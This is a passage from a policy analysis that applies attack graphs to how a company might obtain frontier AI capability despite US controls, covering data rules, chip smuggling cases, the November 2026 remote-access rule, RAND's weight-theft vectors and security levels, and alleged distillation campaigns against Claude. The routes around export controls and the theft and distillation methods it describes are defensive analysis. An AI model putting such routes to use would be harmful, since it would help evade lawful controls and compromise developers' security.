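One American rule, the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, singles out particular countries, as chip controls do. It took effect on 8 April 2025. It applies to access by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, and by people and companies with ties to them, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), covers personal identifiers, precise locations, biometric data, genetic and similar biological data, financial and health records, and data related to the government.

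The rule applies to training data in two ways, the first of which is through sales. Under *§ 202.301*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, no US person may knowingly take part in data brokerage that gives this sort of data to a country of concern or a covered person. The law firm Jackson Lewis explains that brokerage includes selling the data, leasing access to it or otherwise transferring it in a commercial transaction. A broker therefore can't sell a Chinese developer a bulk file of American health records, for training or any other purpose.

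The second way is through the trained model. In the regulation's first example of a banned transaction, the American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data about Americans, and the chatbot can reproduce or disclose that data. Another law firm's note, Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Issues Final Rule*, says that giving a covered person AI-generated information based on bulk identifiers could also break the rule if the recipient knows the algorithm and can use it to recover the identifiers.

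In both cases the rule is meant to protect the people in the data, not to deny anyone the means of training a frontier model. It would be poorly suited to that second goal, because language models learn largely from web pages, books and code, most of which is not bulk sensitive data about Americans.

Even with a rule written for the purpose, it would be hard to cut off a company's data. Beneath the data node is an OR node with a long list of sources, and the defender would have to close nearly all of them. Doing so would stop the company, because the data node sits under the AND node for training, which requires every input.

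Suppose the company could get adequate data from any of six independent sources, and has an even chance with each. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.98. Compare this with an input that has a single source:

| Control | One source | Six sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Halves the chance at every source | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Closes one source completely | 0 | 0.97 |

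Halving the company's chance of getting the data from each of six sources takes a lot of effort and lowers its overall chance by only about a sixth. Closing one source barely lowers it at all. Because data can be copied, someone else may still get it from a source that is closed to the company and pass it on.

Computing power is a better target on both counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish it from data, algorithms and trained models. Training runs are detectable because they take place in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Access to advanced chips is excludable because governments can restrict it. Computing power is also quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical limit. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, whereas nobody could list every place that holds useful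 text.

This argument applies to data in general, but some data has only one owner. A drug company may have decades of unpublished laboratory results, and a developer may have records of how millions of people use its model. If the goal were a model for designing drugs that required the company's results, the data node would have a single source beneath it, and a control there could be as strong as any control on chips. The goal in the third tree is a comparable general model, for which a developer can usually replace one body of text with another.

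Researchers have not yet settled how far controls on inputs other than chips could go. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including what levers exist for controlling AI development and deployment besides computing power and security.

### Existing lists of routes and controls

An article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, describes how China acquires AI technology through smuggling, corporate insiders, hacking and the recruitment of researchers. This list can help an analyst spot forgotten routes. But a company that wants to train its own model needs both the chips that smuggling provides and the know-how that recruitment provides, so it is partly wrong to read the list as a set of alternatives under an OR node. Stopping either route could stop the training if the company had no other source for the missing input.

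Ansari's taxonomy covers controls instead of routes. It sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by whether they monitor how people use computing power, verify their claims about it, or enforce limits. It rates each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A government could use the ratings to judge what it could build and how soon, but they don't measure the chance that an adversary would get past a mechanism once it was in place.

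Sorting by function also doesn't show which controls back each other up. Two of Ansari's monitoring mechanisms guard the renting route in sequence. The first is identity checks on cloud providers' customers, and the second is software that recognises AI training from the way a cluster behaves. If a customer lies successfully about its identity, the software may still detect what it runs. A third mechanism, a meter built into the chip to count its calculations, could guard smuggled chips as well as rented ones because it would stay with the chip. It is therefore a candidate for a shared control, but Ansari rates it as still requiring research and development.

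The identity check and the recognition software also have gaps. A customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several others. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. An analyst who put 0.05 into the tree as the chance of evading such a classifier would be using the error rate for customers who weren't trying to evade it.

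Barnett's work is the closest of these to a graph. The unwanted event at the top is governments losing the ability to restrain AI development, and he describes 15 pathways to it in four groups: failures to track hardware, methods that make limits on training less effective, the arrival of dangerous models, and political obstacles. A table shows which pathways can cause others and which can make the effects of others worse. For example, if governments lose track of existing chips, better training methods become more dangerous because there is more unwatched hardware to use them on. Barnett also rates how hard each pathway would be to reverse, and he rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

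None of these works joins chips, rented computing, weights and people in a single attack graph with probabilities or costs on its steps. Barnett's table has the connections but no probabilities, and some of its connections would be awkward to quantify. "Makes worse" means that the chance of one step depends on whether another has happened, so the analyst needs two figures for that step and can't treat the connection as an AND or an OR. Suppose the chance that somebody trains a dangerous model on unwatched chips is 0.1 if governments have kept track of most hardware and 0.4 if they haven't, and the chance that they lose track is 0.3. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. If a step depends on whether each of three other pathways has happened, the analyst may need as many as eight figures for it.

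## Buying, smuggling and renting computing power

In the training tree, computing power is an OR node with three sources beneath it: chips bought or smuggled from abroad, rented chips, and domestic chips. The first branch needs further splitting, because different controls apply to a licensed sale to Beijing, a sale to a subsidiary in Singapore and a smuggled shipment.

| Route | Controls, in the order the company meets them |
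|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | Limits on performance and quantity; checks on the buyer and its users; a laboratory test; BIS's decision; permission from the Chinese authorities |
| Purchase through a foreign subsidiary | The seller's check on the parent company; a licence that BIS normally refuses |
| Smuggling | The seller's check on the stated buyer; a licence for the transit country, if it needs one; customs; inspections after delivery |
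| Rental abroad | Very few before November 2026; since then, a licence for the data centre's chips and checks on its customers |
| Domestic chips | Licences for chips made at foreign factories; limits on memory and manufacturing equipment |

Most of these rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved (National Law Review, 2026). Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick for other chips, has a TPP of 15,832, based on about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both lengths.

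### Buying with a licence

BIS used to review applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Nvidia's H200 (15,832) and AMD's MI325X (20,919) are under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 (about 36,000) is far over it.

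To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to satisfy several conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
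- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

The 50% limit means this route has a maximum capacity as well as a chance of success. If American customers had received 600,000 units of a chip (an invented number), Chinese customers could receive at most 300,000, even with perfect paperwork. A company that needs more than this route can supply has to use another source as well.

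An American licence is also not enough by itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, China discourages purchases of American AI chips in order to help its own manufacturers, although in 2026 it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Permission from Beijing therefore sits under the same AND node as permission from Washington, and either government can close this route.

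### Buying through a subsidiary

A Chinese company may instead ask its subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia to buy the chips. The US has required a licence for such sales since November 2023, but there was some confusion about whether the requirement still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

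Exporters asked BIS whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that it still applied to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is located. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

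Together with the January rule, this means that an application to ship H200s to a company's building in Beijing can get case-by-case review, while an application to ship the same chips to its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur faces a presumption of denial.

The control depends on the seller finding out who the ultimate parent is. If the subsidiary hides its parent behind another owner, it becomes a front company, and its purchase can be the first step in smuggling or renting.

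### A smuggling case step by step

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced three charges against him over servers allegedly worth more than $300 million. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) lists the charges as conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to commit money laundering. All details of the scheme below are allegations.

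1. **Purchase.** Lui and others gave manufacturers false documents saying that the servers were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million.
2. **Export.** A packing list recorded the shipment of these 27 servers from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur.
3. **Diversion.** Freight companies sent servers on from Malaysia and Singapore to China without a licence. Soon after the shipment to Kuala Lumpur, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone to China.
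4. **Payment.** Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024.

The details of the order and the email come from the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment. An FBI official said that Lui sold the servers to the Chinese government, but The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* refers only to buyers in China.

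If the allegations are true, the only serious control on this route before the chips left the United States was the manufacturer's check on the stated user. Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time, so no US official had to approve the export. The licence requirement applied at the third step, when the servers were already abroad and held by people who did not intend to apply for one.

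The case also took a long time to bring. Prosecutors date the scheme to 2023 and 2024 and obtained the indictment in September 2026. By the time of any conviction, the chips may have been training models for two years or more.

At the H100 order's price of about $281,000 per server, $300 million would, as a rough estimate, buy 1,070 servers, or around 8,500 H100s if each server held eight. The true mix of hardware was different, since Lui is also accused of exporting older A100 chips.

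Prosecutors in other US cases describe different ways past the same kinds of checks. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares prosecutions of 14 defendants. In one, the buyer of record was an estate agency that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. In another, workers at an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a brand that didn't exist.

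Willy Sun, the broker in the replica-server case, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced guilty pleas from a Houston company and its owner, and seizures of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

### Estimating what nobody declares

Epoch AI added up the smuggling reported in court cases and press investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which also allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, and the top of its range is 1.6 million. The median equals nearly eighty operations on the scale of the Lui case.

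The range is wide because the calculation depends on two things that are hard to observe, which Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* identifies as the share of smuggling that goes undetected and the share of suspicious shipments that really reached China. The replica servers case illustrates the second problem. Prosecutors say the intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they describe specific diversions to China worth at least $510 million. Counting every purchase as smuggled would give a figure almost five times as high.

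A newer, higher estimate came in November 2026 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. It did not give a number of chips or explain how it converted between chips and power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that this would be about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts.

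An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 2.1 million of them would be well above the top of Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year, which may explain part of the difference. But if the 1.5 gigawatts also includes power for cooling and the rest of the server, the number of chips is lower. At 1,400 watts per chip, for example, it would be about 1.1 million, within the range. Epoch AI's estimate is the better one to use in a graph for now, because its method and uncertainty are public.

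Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Customs offices can record the same legal shipment differently, for example if it travels through Hong Kong.

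### Why renting was outside the rules

US export regulations were developed to control goods, software and technical information that cross borders. A company that rents a chip in Malaysia sends in its data and gets back a trained model, but the chip doesn't move. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled item to the user (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

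In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not state whether this included chips that a Chinese company rented from another owner, and many companies assumed that it didn't. In August 2026, *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described renting in Thailand or Malaysia as perfectly legal. BIS's enforcement staff had just begun listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips.

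Estimates of China's rented computing power come from models, because data centres do not usually publish their customers' names. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. In April, the same outlet had estimated more than a third. Its new model also suggests that rented chips make up a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Their share is larger there because they tend to be in much larger clusters than domestic chips.

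The Institute for Progress has a similar estimate. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute estimated rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million. It expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, assuming that renting remained available.

### Did the chip controls push demand into renting?

The claim that controls displaced demand can mean either that Chinese companies rented computing power abroad because they could not buy it, or that their demand led to the construction of Southeast Asia's data centres. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Renting abroad is inconvenient, as it was for the company whose engineers carried 60 hard drives to Malaysia, and it makes the customer dependent on a foreign provider. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs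 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in six leading models from four Chinese developers. If he is right, the developers must have rented or smuggled the chips, because they could not buy them legally.

Even without controls, many Chinese developers would probably have rented computing power instead of buying it, as many American developers do. But they could have rented it from a data centre in China, so the controls may have affected their choice of location more than their decision to rent.

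The second claim is much harder to establish. The National Law Review points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, and concludes that demand moved to them. The timing fits, but it also fits several other explanations:

- The US introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Demand for AI chips then rose almost everywhere, so some growth in Southeast Asia would have happened anyway.
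- Some of the imported chips may have continued to China. Import figures count a smuggled server in the same way as one that stays in Malaysia and serves a tenant.
- American, local and Chinese companies all have customers in the region and may want servers near them.
- Cheap land, available electricity or tax breaks may have attracted builders who would have found tenants of any nationality.

Comparing countries is one way to separate these explanations. Suppose, to use invented figures, that data-centre capacity grew from 100 to 700 megawatts in a country with many Chinese tenants, and from 100 to 500 in a similar country with few. A reasonable first estimate would attribute the extra 200 megawatts of growth to Chinese demand and the other 400 to other causes. The National Law Review's argument is based only on growth in the first kind of country.

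Some of that extra 200 might still be unrelated to the controls, because Chinese companies were expanding abroad anyway. An analyst could check which chips they rented; if these were mostly chips they could not buy at home, the controls would be the likelier cause.

The first claim matters more for the attack graph, because a control on sales makes renting more attractive to the company whether or not its demand caused a building boom.

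### Chips designed in China

The last route is for the company to use non-American chips, and Huawei's Ascend processors are the main option. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimated in April 2026 that Huawei would produce 300,000 to 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, that year. It rated the 910C as slightly worse for training than the H20, a chip that Nvidia made weaker for the Chinese market.

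China's "domestic" processors have been only partly domestic. A finished processor needs dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and high-bandwidth memory next to them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei relied on a stock of dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out, but thought the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have enough capacity to replace it.

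Dies and memory sit under an AND node. When the graph measures quantities, an AND node's value is the smallest amount beneath it. If Huawei had enough dies for 800,000 processors and enough memory for 500,000 (again invented numbers), it could finish 500,000. Another 100,000 dies would not increase output, but a control that removed memory for 100,000 processors would reduce it by 100,000. A memory shortage can therefore limit Huawei's output even while SMIC expands.

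A Chinese designer can also send its designs to a factory abroad. US rules presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, and a factory has to overcome this presumption before it can treat them as uncontrolled. Until November 2026 it had several ways to do so.

### The rule of November 2026

The interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026. "Interim final" means BIS enforces the rule while accepting public comments, here until 19 January 2027. The National Law Review divides the rule into controls on renting computing power, on diversion through third countries, and on Chinese designs made in foreign factories.

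The control on renting applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. Those companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

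Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold. A separate source confirms the figure for each chip. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, which is 15,800 each. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
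| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Just passing the threshold would take 95 servers with eight H100s each, which would cost about $27 million at the price in the Lui order. That is a small cluster for a leading developer. Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model was 10,000 chips, about thirteen times as many. If the work depended only on the number of chips times their running time, a job that took 10,000 H100s three months would take 757 of them more than three years.

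A company might try to rent 757 chips in each of fourteen data centres, for a total of more than 10,000. The rule addresses this by counting "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Training one large model across the sites would require close coordination, which would probably make them linked.

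In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

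The control still applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips to serve local customers and later offers Chinese customers access to them above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients of this rule even when the original sale did not need a licence.

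To limit diversion, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt for the first five countries if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exemption does not cover the control on renting, which also applies to American-run data centres abroad.

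Data centres that were already providing this amount of computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS has set the deadline for 17 February 2027.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the new one

The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, covering any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some weaker ones. The rule also put countries into tiers. Each country in the second tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import advanced chips with a total TPP of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group.

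A limit on a country's total chip imports restricts smuggling and renting together. If Malaysia can import only 50,000 H100s, smugglers and companies that rent out chips have to share them, and BIS doesn't need to find out who rents each one. But the limit also affects hospitals, universities and local companies with no connection to China. The November rule targets Chinese customers much more narrowly, but it works only if somebody correctly identifies them.

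It is also stricter about small amounts. The Diffusion Rule let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence, which is more than twice the new threshold.

### Where the rule sits in the graph

For renting, the rule adds several controls in series. A data centre's chip supplier has to check how the data centre screens customers, the data centre has to screen them, and BIS has to approve a licence if a customer's access exceeds the threshold. For smuggling, the new licences for the five countries add a government decision at a point where the alleged Lui route had none. For Chinese-designed chips made abroad, the rule removes some of the ways a factory could treat them as uncontrolled.

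The checks on renting could fail together, however, because the supplier mostly reviews the data centre's own screening. A front company that deceives the data centre will probably deceive the supplier too, and a dishonest data centre can prepare the false information itself. Officials who visited the data centre and compared its tenants with its electricity use would be harder to fool.

Several ways to get computing power remain open:

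- **Access below the threshold.** A data centre can let Chinese companies use up to 757 H100s without a licence under this control. On WilmerHale's reading, the count covers all the listed companies' access at a site, so several Chinese tenants would have to share that amount. This is too little to train a frontier model quickly, but it is plenty for running one. With the invented figure of 200 people per cluster of eight chips, 757 chips could serve 18,800 people at the same time.
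- **Data centres in the United States.** Chips that never leave the country are not exports. ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese firm can still rent in Virginia, though it expects BIS to clarify this.
- **Recommendation systems.** The rule exempts computing power used only to rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports it to BIS. A tenant could claim this use and train something else, and somebody would have to notice.
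- **Other transit countries.** A smuggler can look for a country where shipments still need no licence. BIS can add countries to its list, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*, reports that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.
- **American recipients abroad.** A smuggler with a genuine company in California could try to use the exemption for US-headquartered recipients. BIS would then have to spot the problem in the monthly reports.
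- **Licensed access.** BIS reviews applications one by one, so it can approve them.

The rule therefore raises the cost of renting large clusters but does not form a blocking set, because the licensed, smuggled and domestic routes remain. A company that needs a certain amount of computing power can combine what those routes supply with the small amounts it can still rent.

### Whether BIS has the authority

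WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but the rule appears to also cover a service that a foreign company provides with a chip it already owns. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, but it has not become law. Critics can reasonably question whether the 2018 act is enough, given that BIS wanted a new law.

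BIS (2026) says the rule stops companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS also argues that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered a data centre if a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of its computing power. On this reading, some renting that people thought was legal violated the 2023 rule, and BIS has invited the companies involved to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

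The argument seems stronger for new chips than for installed ones. A licence for shipping a chip to a data centre controls an export, even if the licence depends on who will use the chip. It is less clear that a chip has been "transferred" when it stays in its rack and a new customer logs in. If a court accepted the control on new shipments but rejected the one on changes of use, a data centre with enough chips could keep its Chinese tenants until it needed to buy more.

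Enforcement is uncertain too. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. If nobody enforces the licence requirement, an excluded actor's chance of getting past that step is close to 1.

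### What anyone can know so far

Most predictions of the rule's effects come from people with a stake in the outcome. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing power. The rule does not attempt to cut off all access.

It would also be hard to tell whether the rule had delayed a model. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when Reuters reported on it a week after the rule took effect. American developers had also been disrupting attempts at distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects that disruption to slow intermediate releases first, and the loss of rented computing power to matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models. Existing data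 centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain their licences, so even a reliable count of rented chips would show little of the rule's effect before then.

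## Obtaining a model without training it

A company that can't get enough computing power to train a frontier model may still be able to get a finished one. It can steal a developer's weights or download weights that a developer has published. It can also distil a model by training another one on answers collected through the original model's public service.

- The company gets an advanced model without training one from scratch (OR)
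  - It steals the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private
  - It distils a model (AND)
    - It collects enough of the model's answers
    - It has another model to train on them
    - It has the chips and engineers for that training
  - It downloads an open model, one whose developer has published the weights

### Stealing the weights

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, mapped the theft route in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

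| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 |
| AI-specific vectors (distillation is one) | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 |

The simplest diagram of this is an OR node with 38 branches. Each branch leads to an AND node, because the thief has to get in, reach the weights and copy them out. To prevent the theft, the developer has to block at least one step in every branch.

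This drawing makes the developer's task look somewhat harder than it is. RAND counts a vector as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needs other vectors to steal them. If a theft has three stages and the thief has four usable vectors at each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to carry it out, but the developer can stop all of them by closing the four vectors at any one stage. However, some thieves can skip a stage, such as an employee who works with the weights and so doesn't need to break in.

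Even so, RAND concludes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a developer from the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief tries all nine categories and has an independent 0.3 chance of success in each. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then about 0.96.

| What the developer does | Chance that the thief succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.96 |
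| Closes eight categories completely and leaves the ninth alone | 0.30 |
| Cuts the chance in every category to 0.03 | 0.24 |

Imperfect measures in all nine categories protect the model slightly better here than perfect measures in eight. And a thief who can tell which category the developer has neglected doesn't need to try the others.

The number of branches that matter depends on the thief. RAND describes five classes of attacker, each able to do everything the weaker classes can, and combined the experts' views on how feasible each vector is for each class. Its five security levels describe the protection a developer needs against each class:

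| Security level | What the developer can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who aim at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A developer worried only about criminals can leave those eight unaddressed, but closing the other thirty isn't enough for a developer that also fears a major state.

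The levels are cumulative. At SL1 the developer uses multifactor authentication, for example. At SL2 it keeps the weights only on servers and tracks the copies. At SL3 it adds an insider-threat programme and a second, independent layer of security. At SL4 it also installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where it stores the weights.

That limit is a control on a shared step, since most thefts over a network end with copying out a very large file. It can work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A cluster that serves 200 people at once, sending each of them ten words a second at six bytes a word, has to send out only 12,000 bytes a second. If the hardware allowed no more than that, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than two and a half years. But the limit doesn't help against a thief with physical access to the hardware, or if the developer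 keeps another copy somewhere without a limit.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, though far fewer than training takes. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. This second requirement adds little protection. RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights, because it is much smaller and more people have to know it. A thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

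### Security at the laboratories since 2024

RAND's feasibility scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, so they don't show how likely an attack on a leading AI laboratory would be to succeed today. Public evidence about the laboratories' progress on security is patchy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same framework to know-how, with 44 attack vectors in nine categories. It also notes that the measures at its lower levels match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", a judgement about common practice that is not based on inspecting any developer's systems.

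The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes a slow start on security at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company said that some staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. One person said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

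Competition gives developers reasons not to slow down for security. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he was not charged with stealing trade secrets, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all warned employees about outsiders seeking information from them. Lebanon24, summarising a Vox report, adds that OpenAI has seen no sign that Alfozan improperly obtained any weights. It also says that a group of outsiders got into Anthropic's internal messages in less than 12 hours.

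These incidents involve conversations and messages, so they are more relevant to the theft of know-how than of weights. The reassigned engineers and staff warnings are signs of effort, but they don't show which of RAND's levels any laboratory has reached.

### Copying a model through its service

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

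In February 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to them, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
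| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Some of the alleged requests asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against a marking scheme. Grades are valuable because a developer can use them in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well.

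These figures are Anthropic's claim. The company says it traced each campaign with high confidence using network addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, and Fortune (2026) reported the account as an allegation. Anthropic competes with the three developers and supports export controls, so it has an interest in how people view the campaigns.

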